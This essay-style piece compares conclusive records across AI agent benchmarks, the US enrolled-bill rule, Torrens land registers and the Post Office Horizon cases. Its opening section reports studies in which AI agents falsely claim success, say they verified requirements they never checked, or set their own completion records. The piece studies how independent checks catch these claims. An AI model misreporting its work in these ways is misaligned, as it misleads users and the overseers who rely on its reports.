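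Advani reports a similarly poor score of 0.54 for judges on AppWorld, but this is weaker evidence because the sample contained only failed runs. The judges were asked whether the agent had completed the task, so a perfect judge would have answered "no" every time and scored 0.5. The judges also included no models from 2026, so newer ones may do better on both tests.

A simple statistical classifier, trained on word patterns in runs with known results, scored 0.83 on τ²-bench. When each method could flag 10 percent of runs for human review, the classifier caught 72 percent of false successes, compared with 13 percent for the best judge. But the classifier has no more access to the database than the judges do, and half of its flags were false alarms. In a preliminary test, rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed the verdicts of both classifiers and judges in roughly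 20 to 25 percent of cases.

### Whether the database row is the event

If the airline's database does have a row marked "refunded", a state-based grader would accept the agent's claim, but the row is only a record of a payment. In τ-bench's shop, the tool for returning goods only changes the order's status to "return requested". *Position* (2026), a paper on agents that improve through use, points out that no real money moves in AppWorld. A check on "world state" may therefore have replaced one record with another. The payment company's confirmation would be a third record, open to the same objection.

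The objection has little force inside a simulation, where a refund is just a row in the database and there is no separate payment for the row to misreport. At a real airline, the same row is only evidence that a payment was made, so an agent with a perfect benchmark score could still leave customers unpaid.

One reply is that a check can be useful without being final. Its usefulness depends on who can write to the record it reads, and whether that record is likely to be wrong whenever the previous one is. Being in a database is not enough, since AppWorld's status field is in one but the agent fills it in itself, much as Kezendirane's agents set their own completion marks.

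A real refund might leave these records:

| Record | Who writes it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Message to the customer | The agent | The agent may never have requested a refund |
| Receipt | The refund tool | The tool may have accepted a request that later fails |
| Row in the airline's database | The airline's software, or the agent through a tool | The row may have changed before any money moved |
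| Payment company's record | The payment company | The customer's bank may reject the payment |
| Entry in the customer's account | The customer's bank | The bank may have credited the wrong amount |

The airline's row contains the same word, "refunded", however the status was set, so whether it is a good check depends on its design. If the agent has a tool that sets the status, it can change the record directly. If the status changes only when the payment company sends a confirmation, the agent normally has to bring about a payment first.

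Independence matters as much as the number of checks. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 of 1,000 refunds never reach the customer, and that the airline's row wrongly reads "refunded" for 40 of them. A second check that misses one unpaid refund in ten, with errors unrelated to the row's, will miss about 4 of those 40. A dashboard that reads the same table will miss all 40. In general,

P(both wrong) = P(first wrong) × P(second wrong | first wrong),

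so a further check helps only to the extent that the last factor is below 1.

Agents that check their own work often fail this test. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 failed runs in which the agents could not see the grader's criteria and had to devise their own tests. In 35 of these runs, the agent wrote a final report, and each time it said it had verified all the requirements. In one hardware-design task, an agent compared a frame from its design with a different frame from a model it had built, found no difference, and concluded that the output was pixel-accurate.

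*StateAct* (2026) describes a more independent check for agents that operate a computer. When an agent says it has finished, a separate checker receives the task and access to the machine, but not the agent's history or explanation. The checker must find the file or database named in the task, and it rejects evidence found only in a file the agent created. In Advani's telecom tasks, the simulated customer could also check the state, and false successes fell to 3 percent of failures. This is consistent with independent checks being useful, but the result covers only one type of task and 15 false successes, so other differences could explain the drop.

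Taking write access away from the agent can make the work harder. In *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, Hsu and Lu (2026) adapted 18 τ-bench tasks so that the agent had no tools and had to ask simulated colleagues to make each change. All four models tested succeeded less often when the tools were split among six colleagues than when one colleague had them all, though the drop was statistically clear for only two models. The colleagues did not reveal which tools they had or refer the agent to one another, which is less help than most offices would give. Because the colleagues acted on the agent's requests, a mistaken request could still produce a wrong database row.

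More distant records also take longer to update. *Verified Tool Calls* warns that a check can report a delayed change as a failed one. A refund may take days to appear in a bank account, so an agent that checks the account after a minute might issue the refund again. The payment company's confirmation is more useful for deciding what to do next, and the bank entry is better for an audit the following week.

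### When the state is a simulated room

Tests with simulated robots use no company database. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) placed agents in simulated houses and gave them tasks such as turning on a lamp. The agents saw only images from their own viewpoint and received no message that an action had worked. Each had to end with a report, which a program compared with the simulator's hidden state. That state settles whether a simulated lamp is on, but an evaluator checking a real lamp would need a camera or an inspector, either of which could be wrong.

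Chen and colleagues gave each agent one score for reaching the goal and another for reaching it and reporting it correctly. Two models, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B, reached the goal in about 40 percent of 1,000 episodes. Doubao both reached the goal and reported it correctly in 37 percent of all episodes, but InternVL did so in only 17 percent, often because it kept moving around after reaching the goal until it ran out of steps. Other models reported too readily, including Claude Sonnet 4, which made a false report in 70 percent of episodes. Across the ten models analysed in detail, between 65 and 88 percent of false success reports came when the agent had made no progress. The agents may have misjudged the scene, or they may have used the report simply to stop.

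Newer models do better in a comparable test, though not perfectly. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had agents control a simulated two-armed robot and compared their claims with a hidden check of the physical result. GPT-6 Astra falsely claimed success in 3 of its 20 failed attempts. Claude Opus 5 did so in 13 of 38 failed attempts with one set of control software and 11 of 41 with another.

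Feedback on individual actions helps only a little with such claims. In *RUIBench* (2026), another test of agents controlling robots, telling agents when an action had failed reduced the share of failed episodes that ended in a completion claim from 87.5 to 81.2 percent. Retrying failed actions automatically reduced it to 75 percent but did not increase the number of tasks completed. The final images the agents had received were often enough to reveal the failure. A fresh AI judge that saw only those images recognised 70 percent of the false claims by Claude Code and 81 percent of those by OpenAI's Codex. The agents had made most of those claims without looking again.

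## The enrolled-bill rule: courts that may not look behind a signed text

Under the enrolled-bill rule, once the presiding officers of both houses of Congress have signed a bill as passed, a United States federal court generally has to accept that Congress passed that text, even if good evidence shows that it did not. A grader that doubts an agent's report, by contrast, can often check the database or the room. The rule makes the signed bill a conclusive record, but not a constitutive one, because the signatures report votes that either took place or did not. An entry in some land registers is constitutive because the entry itself establishes ownership.

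### From the vote to the signatures

The US Constitution requires the House of Representatives and the Senate to approve exactly the same text, which then goes to the President to sign. *Public Citizen v. United States District Court for the District of Columbia* (Edwards, 2007) describes the steps that a federal statute sets for passing the text between them. When one house passes a bill, its staff print the text as the engrossed bill. The Clerk of the House or the Secretary of the Senate signs it and sends it to the other house, which votes on it. After both houses have passed the bill, staff print it again as the enrolled bill. The Speaker of the House and the President of the Senate (the US vice president, or the senator who stands in) sign the enrolled bill before it goes to the President of the United States.

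Members finish voting before the enrolled bill exists. If a clerk makes a mistake in either printing, the President may sign a text that one or both houses never approved.

### The missing tobacco section

In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court dealt with a discrepancy between the signed text of the tariff act of 1890 and the journals of both houses, their official minutes. The journals showed that the houses had passed a section 30 giving rebates of tobacco tax. The text that the Speaker, the Vice-President and the President signed did not contain it.

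The importers who challenged the 1890 act had no particular interest in tobacco, but the act had raised the duties on their goods. Marshall Field & Co., the Chicago department store, had paid duty on woollen dress goods and silk embroidery, and two New York firms had paid it on lace and coloured cotton. If the act was void, the lower rates of an 1883 act still applied and the importers could claim refunds.

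To get that result, they had to show that one missing section invalidated the entire act. Their lawyers argued that the House had agreed to cut the tobacco tax only if the rebate came with it, and that the Senate had struck out the rebate but given way when the House insisted. Congress, they argued, had therefore never agreed to what the signed text provided, a tax cut without the rebate.

The Court refused to consider the journals and upheld the duties for three reasons. First, when the presiding officers sign a bill in open session, the two houses officially declare that they passed it, and judges owe a coequal branch enough respect to accept that declaration. The Constitution requires each house to keep a journal, but the Court took the purpose of that requirement to be openness, and left Congress to decide how to authenticate its bills. Second, if journals could defeat a signed statute,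 anyone who disliked a law could search the minutes for a flaw, and nobody could safely rely on the printed text. Third, junior officials compiled the journals in the rush of legislative business, so the journals were more likely to be wrong than the signatures.

The last reason depends on how common each kind of error is, and the Court did not count either. Suppose, with invented figures, that one signed text in 1,000 differs seriously from what the houses passed, and that the journal contradicts every such text but also wrongly contradicts 1 percent of sound statutes. On these figures the Court was right to be wary, because striking down every statute the journal contradicted would void about 11 in 1,000, and Congress had properly passed 10 of those.

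But the journals of both houses contained section 30. If each house's clerks made their errors independently, both journals would wrongly contradict only about one sound statute in 10,000. If courts struck down statutes on the evidence of both journals, roughly ten of every eleven they struck down would be defective. Unreliable journals are therefore a reason to demand strong evidence, which the importers arguably had, but not much of a reason to refuse all evidence. The refusal has to rest on respect for Congress and on legal certainty.

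An obvious objection is that the rule lets an official's error or fraud become law. The Court thought fraud too unlikely to matter, since the presiding officers, the clerks and the committees that check enrolled bills would all have to conspire. That is a reasonable answer about fraud, but it doesn't cover mistakes, which require no conspiracy, and the case before the Court apparently involved a mistake. The Court thought the alternative to tolerating mistakes would be worse. Congress could also fix its own errors, and had already fixed this one by passing the missing section as a separate law at its next session.

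### A journal that the Court did read

On the same day, the Court did look at the journal in another customs case, United States v. Ballin. The parties disputed whether the House had a quorum, the majority of members that the Constitution requires for doing business. Only 138 members had voted, all for the bill, which was too few. The Speaker had then listed 74 others who were in the chamber but would not vote, and a new House rule allowed him to count them.

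The two decisions are compatible, but only barely. *Field v. Clark* left open what a court should do about matters that the Constitution requires a house to enter in its journal. Those matters include members' votes, if a fifth of those present ask for them to be recorded, but did not include the importers' missing section. In *Ballin* the Court assumed, without deciding, that it could consult the journal about such matters, and said that if it did, it would have to take the journal as true.

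So the Court accepted one official record in place of another, without asking who had been in the chamber that day. It held that the House could choose any reasonable method of establishing that a majority was present but could not use its rules to ignore limits in the Constitution, a qualification that became important 134 years later.

### State courts that chose the journal

Some US states follow the opposite rule, called the journal-entry rule. Their courts may consult the legislature's journals and may strike down a signed act if the journals show that it did not pass as the state constitution requires. The importers' lawyers in *Field v. Clark* cited more than twenty decisions, nearly all from state courts, including *Moody v. State* from Alabama. They told the Court that in all of these cases a material difference between the bill passed and the bill signed had made the whole act void.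 The Supreme Court preferred the reasoning of other states, such as New Jersey, whose courts treated the signed copy as conclusive.

Under the journal-entry rule, a court also has to decide case by case which discrepancies matter. In a Michigan case that the same lawyers described, the legislature had passed an act authorising a bounty tax, and a clerk preparing it for the governor wrote "county" for "bounty" in the title. The body of the act had the right word, so nobody could be misled, and the court let the act stand. Judge Thomas Cooley nevertheless doubted that a law could be valid if it differed in an essential respect from what the two houses had passed. The enrolled-bill rule appeals to judges partly because they never have to decide which differences are essential.

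### Thirteen months or thirty-six

The strength of the federal rule became clear in a dispute over Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, gave the following account in its complaint, and Edwards described the facts as largely undisputed:

| Step | Months of Medicare payments for certain equipment |
|---|---|
| The Senate passes the bill | 13 |
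| A Senate clerk sends the engrossed bill to the House | 36, by mistake |
| The House passes the bill | 36 |
| The Senate clerk notices the mistake and prepares the enrolled bill | 13 |
| The presiding officers and President George W. Bush sign | 13 |

The House had therefore never voted for the text that became the Deficit Reduction Act of 2005. Like the importers, Public Citizen objected to a different provision. It often filed lawsuits, and the act raised the fee for filing one in federal district court from $250 to $350.

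Public Citizen argued that *Field v. Clark* ruled out only congressional journals and left other evidence available. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, disagreed, holding that the rule is meant to prevent any inquiry into what the houses passed, whatever the evidence. Once a court has a properly signed bill, it must dismiss a claim that the houses passed different texts. The court therefore did not decide whether they had passed the same text, and the act remained in force.

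The case shows how much a conclusive record can depend on whoever prepares it. If the clerk had left the mistake alone and the officers had signed the 36-month version, courts would have had to enforce 36 months, although the Senate had voted for 13. The clerk seems to have been trying to fix the mistake, and the House might well have accepted 13 months if asked. But the constitutional procedure for correcting the text was another House vote, and the enrolled-bill rule prevented courts from requiring one.

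The unreliability of journals is also a weak defense of the result, since no one seriously disputed what had happened. The decision had to rest on certainty and respect for Congress. Those reasons are stronger here than they might seem, because the act made extensive changes to Medicare and Medicaid and provided relief for victims of Hurricane Katrina. Voiding the whole act would have affected far more people than those concerned about filing fees.

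### A quorum of absent members

In November 2026 another federal appeals court avoided applying the rule. During the COVID-19 pandemic the House had let absent members authorise a colleague, by signed letter, to vote for them and record them as present. Under the House's resolution, members recorded as present by proxy counted toward the quorum.

The House used this procedure on 23 December 2022 to pass a $1.7 trillion spending bill by 225 votes to 201. Of its 431 serving members, 226 took part by proxy, so at most 205 could have been in the chamber. Representative Chip Roy of Texas pointed out that there was no physical quorum and asked how to challenge the count. The presiding member, G. K. Butterfield, replied that a quorum was present under the House's rules. After both houses had passed the bill, their presiding officers signed the enrolled copy, and President Joe Biden signed it into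 law.

The bill contained the Pregnant Workers Fairness Act, which requires employers to make accommodations such as time off for medical appointments and exemptions from heavy lifting. Texas sued to stop the federal government from enforcing that act against it. The government relied on the enrolled-bill rule and argued that, even if that rule did not apply, the Constitution allows members to be counted toward a quorum by proxy.

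Texas won in the trial court, the Northern District of Texas, which ruled in *State of Texas v. Department of Justice et al* (2024) that the enrolled-bill doctrine had limited application to constitutional requirements and did not prevent a decision on the proxy rule. In August 2025 a panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, reversed by two votes to one. Graves (2025), in *State of Texas v. Bondi*, agreed that the enrolled-bill rule did not prevent a decision but held that the Constitution does not require members to be physically present. The full court vacated the panel's decision in January 2026 and took up the case itself, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Congress Covid Proxy Vote Gets Full Fifth Circuit Review* (2026).

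On 20 November 2026 the full court ruled for Texas by nine votes to eight. In *State of Texas v. Blanche*, Wilson (2026) held for the majority that the enrolled-bill rule did not apply because the two sides did not dispute how the bill passed. Both agreed that the House had reached a quorum only by counting proxies. The remaining question was a legal one, and the majority held that such a quorum did not satisfy the Constitution.

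### Whether agreed facts make the difference

The distinction between fact and law has some support in earlier cases. In *United States v. Munoz-Flores* (1990), the Supreme Court reviewed a claim that a law was a revenue bill and had not begun in the House, as the Constitution requires. The Court wrote in a footnote that *Field v. Clark* does not apply where "a constitutional provision is implicated". Read literally, the footnote would abolish the enrolled-bill rule, since the Constitution also requires both houses to pass the same text. The court in *Public Citizen* thought it implausible that the Supreme Court had meant to do that in a footnote. Graves read the footnote more modestly, as confirming that the rule concerns what evidence a court may use to establish that a bill passed.

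The government preferred Justice Antonin Scalia's separate opinion in *Munoz-Flores*. Scalia argued that courts should accept Congress's official statement of where a bill began, just as they would accept its statement that the required quorum had passed the bill. The rest of the Court did not adopt Scalia's view, but the view fits some of the language in *Field v. Clark*, which treats the signatures as establishing passage "according to the forms of the Constitution". If the signatures establish that, they also establish that a quorum was present.

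In a later case, NLRB v. Noel Canning (2014), the Supreme Court said that it would not investigate who was actually on the Senate floor if the Senate's journal showed a quorum "under a valid Senate rule". The Senate presumes a quorum until a senator questions it, so the Court was willing to accept a record of attendance that everyone knew might be false. But the word "valid" leaves room for a challenge like Texas's, which accepted the House's count and attacked the rule behind it.

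The different outcomes are better explained by what each challenger wanted a court to contradict than by the absence of a factual dispute alone. The facts in the Public Citizen case were scarcely disputed either, and the court still refused to consider them. Public Citizen wanted to prove that the signed bill misreported an event, because the House had never voted for the 13-month figure. Texas accepted every official account of what the House had done, but argued that those events did not amount to a valid vote.

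The House had tried to make an entry of "present" constitutive, so that a member counted as present because a colleague had recorded it, wherever the member was. The majority answered that the Constitution makes presence an event, so a House rule cannot turn it into an entry. In the panel's view, the Constitution left the House free to count participation by proxy, so the entries were not false.

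This explanation supports the majority's position on the enrolled-bill rule more persuasively than the majority's emphasis on agreed facts. If signatures also settled questions of law, the House could declare ten members a quorum and no court could object. That danger does not arise when a clerk miscopies a number. The line is still awkward, because a court now ignores a plain error in the text of a law but may strike down the same law over how members were counted.

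### How far the ruling reaches

Judge James Graves wrote in dissent that the majority had read into the Constitution a physical-presence requirement that is not there (Raymond, 2026, *US House unconstitutionally passed spending bill in 2022, court rules*). He also asked why the ruling should affect only "one small sliver" of the bill if the House had passed all of it unlawfully. The dissenters added that no member of Congress had objected to the lack of a quorum and that Texas had accepted most of the money the bill gave it (Durbin, 2026, *Appeals court says federal law requiring accommodations for pregnant workers is unconstitutional*).

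The point about objections is formally correct but matters little, since Roy had raised the problem and Butterfield had answered that the rules settled it. The point about money is a complaint about fairness and does not affect whether there was a quorum.

Graves's question about the sliver is harder to dismiss. Part of the answer is procedural, since Texas had asked for relief from only two provisions, and the trial court found that only one of them had caused it the kind of harm that allows a lawsuit. But the majority's reasoning about the quorum isn't specific to pregnant workers. Texas won relief from one part of the act by arguing that the whole act was defective, whereas the importers of 1892 lost in the Supreme Court when they argued that a defect in one section should invalidate the whole act.

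The court's order only stops the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, from enforcing the act against the state of Texas. The decision has a broader effect as a precedent. Supporters of the act told Durbin that the decision invalidates it throughout Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and the decision could invite challenges to other laws that the House passed by proxy.

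At the hearing in May 2026, one judge predicted that the case would go to the Supreme Court if Texas won (Gurrieri, 2026, *5th Circ. Judge Hints PWFA Fight May Be Headed For Justices*). A Better Balance, an advocacy group that led the campaign for the act, also expected an appeal. The Justice Department, which had continued to defend the law under President Donald Trump, did not immediately comment on the ruling.

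### The price of a final answer

The main benefit of the enrolled-bill rule is that people can act on a statute without investigating its history. A taxpayer or a hospital can plan on the basis of the printed law. The rule also removes an incentive to search for discrepancies in the paperwork. Each of these lawsuits came from someone who wanted to escape a particular duty, fee or obligation and had found a defect that might let them. Large statutes burden many people, so if any discrepancy could defeat a statute, someone would nearly always have a reason to look for one.

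*Texas v. Blanche* reduces this certainty, though less than the journal-entry rule does. It mainly exposes to challenge the laws that the House passed between May 2020 and the end of 2022 with too few members in the chamber. Challengers can find the number of members who used proxies in the Congressional Record, the published account of proceedings, so they do not have to search for hidden errors. But a reader of one of these statutes can no longer tell from the signed text alone whether a court will enforce it.

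A court could instead presume that the signed text is correct but allow strong evidence to rebut it, as English courts have done with computer records. That would probably have changed the result in both *Field v. Clark* and the Public Citizen case, where the evidence was good. But every statute would also stay open to challenge by anyone with enough evidence, and judges would have to decide in each case how much was enough.

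Making a record conclusive gives people more reason to control it. A court bound by the enrolled-bill rule cannot correct a false enrolled bill, so errors must be caught before the bill is signed or fixed by Congress afterwards. Clerks, committees and hundreds of members who know what they voted for can catch errors before the signing. These safeguards are better than those on a completion mark that an AI agent sets for itself, but in 2006 they did not lead to a second House vote.

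Afterwards, Congress can pass the law again, as it did with the tobacco rebate, but someone has to persuade it to, and the people harmed by the error usually cannot call a vote. That is true whichever way a court decides. The importers had to keep paying duties under a text that Congress had not passed in that form. Pregnant employees of the state of Texas lost federal enforcement of protections that both houses had voted for, because too many representatives had been absent when they voted.

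## Land registers in which the entry itself makes the owner

An entry in a land register can itself make someone the owner of a house. In England, Australia and New Zealand, a buyer of registered land becomes its legal owner only when the registrar enters the buyer's name. If a forgery leads the registrar to enter the wrong person's name, that person usually becomes the owner, at least until someone corrects the entry.

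### From a chain of deeds to a register

In the older system, whether a buyer owned a house depended on whether the seller had owned it and had really transferred it, and the same condition applied to every earlier sale. A forged deed transferred nothing, so neither the recipient nor anyone who later bought from them got the house, however honest they were. Deeds were evidential records, and a buyer's lawyer had to read the old ones and judge whether the transfers they described were genuine.

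The risk of a bad title grows with each transfer in such a chain. Suppose, with invented figures, that one transfer in 500 is defective and that time never cures a defect. After 20 transfers, the chance that the current owner has a bad title is 1 − 0.998²⁰, or about 4 percent, and every new buyer has to check for it again.

Robert Torrens introduced the bill that replaced this system in South Australia, and ended his first speech on it by exclaiming that Carthage must be destroyed. Croucher (2008) explains in *Delenda est Carthago* that by Carthage, Torrens meant anything that hindered quick and reliable transfers of land. Other places copied his system, which now bears his name.

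In the Australian case *Breskvar v Wall*, Chief Justice Garfield Barwick described the Torrens system as "not a system of registration of title but a system of title by registration". Under Torrens, ownership comes from the entry in the register, so the registered person can own the land even if the deed behind the entry was void. A system of registration of title would instead record ownership that came from somewhere else, such as a deed. Teh's article on the case, *Breskvar v. Wall* (1974), traces the eighty-year argument over how far this principle goes.

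### One forgery under three rules

The argument concerned indefeasibility, which the Privy Council, the London court that then heard New Zealand's final appeals, defined in *Frazer v Walker* (1966) as a registered owner's "immunity from attack by adverse claim". Under immediate indefeasibility, innocent buyers are immune as soon as they register, even if the transfer to them was forged. Under deferred indefeasibility, the former owner can take the land back from a buyer who registered a forged transfer, but not from the next honest buyer who relies on the register and registers. A lender who registers a mortgage gets the same protection for it.

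Suppose a forger signs A's name on a transfer of A's house to B, who is innocent, pays the forger the full value of £300,000 and registers. B then borrows £200,000 from C, who registers a mortgage on the house. The forger disappears, and B spends the loan and cannot repay it. Before any compensation, the results are:

| Rule | Who has the house | A loses | B loses | C loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
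| Older system | A, free of the mortgage | £0 | £100,000 | £200,000 |
| Deferred indefeasibility | A, subject to C's mortgage | £200,000 | £100,000 | £0 |
| Immediate indefeasibility | B, subject to C's mortgage | £300,000 | £0 | £0 |

Each row adds up to £300,000, the amount the forger took. Once the forger has gone, the rule determines only which innocent person bears that loss, though it may also affect how carefully people guard against future forgeries.

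Deferred indefeasibility goes back to *Gibbs v Messer* (1891), a case from Victoria. Mrs Messer went overseas and left her certificate of title with her solicitor, Cresswell. He forged and registered a transfer to "Hugh Cameron", who did not exist. He then posed as Cameron's agent and borrowed money from the McIntyres on a forged mortgage. The Privy Council gave Mrs Messer her land back free of the mortgage.

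The McIntyres were innocent, but unlike C, they had dealt with a forger rather than a registered owner. Lord Watson said that if Cameron had been a real person and had granted the mortgage himself, honest lenders could have enforced it. A forged transfer, once registered, did not protect the person who received it, but it could become "the root of a valid title" for the next honest buyer.

Teh points out a gap in this reasoning. If the forged transfer gave B nothing, B had nothing to mortgage to C. The result makes sense only if the entry in the register makes B the owner, while leaving A with a right to take the house back.

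In *Frazer v Walker*, Mrs Frazer borrowed £3,000 from the Radomskis and forged her husband's signature on a mortgage of the Auckland farm they owned together. The Radomskis registered the mortgage and, when she did not repay, sold the farm to Walker. According to France-Hudson's *Mr Frazer versus Mr Walker* (2025), Mr Frazer apparently knew nothing until a bailiff arrived. The Privy Council held that the mortgage could not be challenged from the moment it was registered, so Walker kept the farm.

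The ruling mattered most for people like the Radomskis, who deal directly with a forger. Walker had bought in good faith from lenders with a registered mortgage, so he would probably have won under deferred indefeasibility too. The Privy Council confined *Gibbs v Messer* to forgeries that use a fictitious owner, rather than overruling it. Teh calls that distinction irrational, since a living person commits the forgery either way.

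### The fraud exception

Neither kind of indefeasibility lets a forger keep land by registering it. In *Breskvar v Wall*, the Breskvars borrowed money from Petrie and, as security, signed a transfer of their land with the recipient's name left blank. Petrie filled in the name of his grandson, Wall, and registered the transfer. A Queensland statute made such a transfer void, but the High Court of Australia held that Wall still became the owner. Because Petrie acted as Wall's agent, his fraud counted against Wall, and the Breskvars could have taken the land back.

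The Breskvars still lost the land, because Petrie had meanwhile agreed to sell it to a company that knew nothing of the fraud. The Breskvars blocked the company's registration, so neither side was protected by an entry in the register. The court ruled for the company because the Breskvars had given Petrie the document that made the fraud possible.

Some courts have also refused full protection to people who paid nothing for their land. In *King v Smail*, a husband gave his wife a half-share of some land, and she registered it. A Victorian judge still allowed a claim against that share on behalf of the husband's creditors. Teh notes that if registration had defeated the claim, debtors could escape their creditors by giving land to innocent relatives.

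The fraud exception stops forgers from keeping the land. But a forger who registers as the owner and mortgages the house to an honest lender can still leave with the loan, and the real owner gets the house back with the mortgage still on it.

### Correcting an entry that creates what it states

An entry that makes someone the owner can still be a mistake. B's entry correctly states who owns the house, because it makes B the owner, but the registrar made it on the basis of a transfer that A never signed. Whether A signed is a separate question about an event, and a court can decide it on the evidence.

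Under section 58 of England's Land Registration Act 2002, registration itself confers legal ownership, even if the transfer behind it was defective. Schedule 4 lets a court or the registrar correct mistakes in the register. A correction that harms a registered owner's title is called rectification, and the court or registrar must normally make it if they have the power to. If the owner is in possession of the land, however, the court or registrar cannot make the correction without the owner's consent, unless the owner helped cause the mistake through fraud or carelessness, or it would be unjust to leave the entry alone.

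Under English law, who gets the house therefore depends partly on who is living there. A would normally get it back if A never moved out, but B has a good chance of keeping it if B has moved in.

The loser can claim compensation under Schedule 8 whether the loss comes from rectifying the register or from a mistake that stays on it. People cannot claim if their own fraud contributed to the loss or their own carelessness entirely caused it.

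### A lender with a forged mortgage

The Court of Appeal's *Swift 1st Ltd v The Chief Land Registrar* (2015) shows how correction and compensation work together. In 2006 someone forged two mortgages on Mrs Rani's home in Ilford, east London. The first secured a £32,000 loan from GE Money, and the second a £64,500 loan from Swift. Swift used £34,403 of its loan to pay off GE Money and sent the rest by cheque to Mrs Rani, who never received it.

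When nobody paid the interest, Swift sued for possession of the house. Mrs Rani replied that both mortgages were forgeries. Swift accepted this, and the court, with both sides' consent, ordered the Land Registry to delete Swift's mortgage. Swift then claimed compensation for losing it.

The registrar argued that Swift lost nothing when the forged mortgage was deleted, because the mortgage had already been worth little. Some rights of people who occupy a property bind buyers and lenders even if the register does not mention them. Mrs Rani had lived in the house throughout, so on this argument her right to have the mortgage removed had limited it from the start.

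A similar argument had succeeded in 1906. A man had innocently taken over a mortgage through a forged transfer, and the court held that he lost nothing when his name was removed from the register, because the forgery had given him nothing. Parliament reversed that result in 1925, and Schedule 8 now treats an innocent person in this position as having suffered a loss "as if the disposition had not been forged". Lord Justice Patten did not find the question easy, but concluded that this wording covered Swift, even though Mrs Rani had been living in the house. The court upheld an award of £90,658.99.

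Mrs Rani kept her home free of the mortgage, and Swift got compensation from public funds. The Court of Appeal also rejected its own earlier ruling that registering a forged transfer gives the buyer only bare legal title, which is ownership in little more than name, and leaves the benefit of ownership with the victim.

### What forged entries cost

Detected registration fraud is rare in England and Wales. According to HM Land Registry's *The true picture of property fraud in England and Wales* (2025), staff identified 86 fraudulent applications out of 4,429,092 in 2024-25, or about one in 51,500. That figure excludes any forgeries not yet detected.

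HM Land Registry's *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) records compensation and costs of £2,441,709 on 775 claims. Only five claims involved fraud or forgery, but they accounted for 38 percent of the total. They averaged about £187,000 each, compared with about £2,000 for the rest. One forged transfer of an entire property cost £580,183. The total for all claims was about half a percent of the year's title registration fees, so a small charge on each transaction could cover it.

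A single year's payments may understate the cost, because people can take many years to discover an error. HM Land Registry has set aside £43.3 million for claims, of which £33.7 million is for errors already in the register that nobody has reported.

Since a false entry can change who owns a house, HM Land Registry also tries to stop forgeries before they reach the register. In one case, the registry's free service alerted the owners of a bungalow that someone had applied to transfer it. They found new locks and a "For Sale" sign there, and the registry cancelled the application. More than 900,000 people or organisations had active alert accounts by the end of March 2026, but an alert helps only an owner who has signed up and reads it in time.

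### Whether the innocent owner should lose

Critics object that immediate indefeasibility rewards the registration of a forgery and moves the loss to an owner who did nothing wrong. Compensation only partly answers this objection, because money may not replace a home or a family farm. France-Hudson, who teaches property law in New Zealand, finds that most students think *Frazer v Walker* unfair until they see the reason for the decision. The court had to choose between two innocent parties, and it put certainty in transactions ahead of justice in the individual case.

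The usual defence is that buyers no longer need to investigate the history of a title. This is a strong argument against the older system, but a weak one for preferring immediate to deferred indefeasibility, because C in the example can ignore the history of the house under both. Lord Watson gave the same reason in *Gibbs v Messer*, even though he denied protection to the McIntyres.

Immediate indefeasibility also protects B against a forgery in B's own purchase. B has some chance of catching that forgery by checking who the seller is, but has less reason to check if registration will give B good title anyway. The better argument for protecting B is that the check can be difficult. Teh notes that a buyer may struggle to establish that the seller is the person on the register, or that someone acting as the owner's agent has permission to sell.

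New Zealand's Land Transfer Act 2017 is a compromise. Innocent buyers still get immediate indefeasibility, but a court may cancel a registration if leaving it in place would be manifestly unjust to the former owner. Forgery alone isn't enough to justify cancellation. The court must refuse to cancel if compensation would properly address the injustice, or if the innocent buyer has already transferred the land to someone else who acted in good faith. An innocent buyer who loses the land can claim compensation from the state.

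Courts have rarely used the power. France-Hudson found only one case in which a court had used it to correct the register. That case involved an official's mistake, not a forgery, and the wrongly registered owners did not object. In another case a judge stressed that the threshold was high.

France-Hudson concludes that Walker would probably still keep the farm today, but would have to spend much more on lawyers. If he lost, compensation would cover the land's value but not his legal costs. Neil Campbell and Rod Thomas, whom France-Hudson quotes, suggest that a buyer may even be better off losing the land and taking the compensation than paying legal bills to keep it.

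## The Post Office Horizon cases: debts claimed from a computer's accounts

An entry in a shop's accounts does not change how much money is in the safe, unlike an entry in a land register, which can make someone an owner. From 1999 the Post Office in the United Kingdom kept its branch accounts on Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed more cash than a branch actually held, the Post Office demanded the difference from the person running the branch. Over the next 16 years more than 900 of these people faced prosecution, many of them over money that had never been missing.

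### How Horizon arrived at a shortfall

Most post offices belong to subpostmasters, who run them as independent businesses, often inside a village shop. They handle the Post Office's cash, taking deposits and paying out pensions. Staff entered each transaction at a Horizon terminal, and the system kept a running figure for what the branch should hold:

expected cash = opening cash + cash received − cash paid out.

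At the end of each accounting period, weekly at first and later monthly, the subpostmaster counted the cash and entered the total. Horizon then calculated

shortfall = expected cash − counted cash.

Anyone could check the cash count by opening the safe, but the expected figure depended on every entry since the last count. A shortfall might therefore mean that someone had stolen money, given too much change or mistyped a transaction, or that Horizon had added or lost an entry. A software fault could produce the same shortfall as theft or wrong change, even though no money had left the till.

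Before starting the next period, the subpostmaster had to pay the shortfall or accept it as a debt to settle later. Horizon offered no way to mark the figure as disputed. A subpostmaster could complain to a telephone helpline, but still had to close the account. Some who could not pay declared cash they did not have, so that the books would balance and the branch could open the next morning. That is false accounting, a criminal offence, and a shortfall that Horizon had recorded in error could lead a subpostmaster to commit it.

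### Liable for losses, charged for shortfalls

The older standard contract made subpostmasters responsible for losses caused by their own "negligence, carelessness or error" or by their assistants. A later version was stricter, but it too applied to losses of cash and stock. A loss is an event, and a shortfall shown in Horizon was at most evidence of one. The Post Office generally treated the shortfall as the loss and asked the subpostmaster for the money.

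Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, refused to pay, and the Post Office sued him for about £25,000. He defended himself because he could not afford a lawyer. In 2007 a High Court judge held that Castleton had to disprove the accounts he had signed, and found that the shortfall was "real, not illusory". The order to pay the Post Office's legal costs, about £321,000, bankrupted him.

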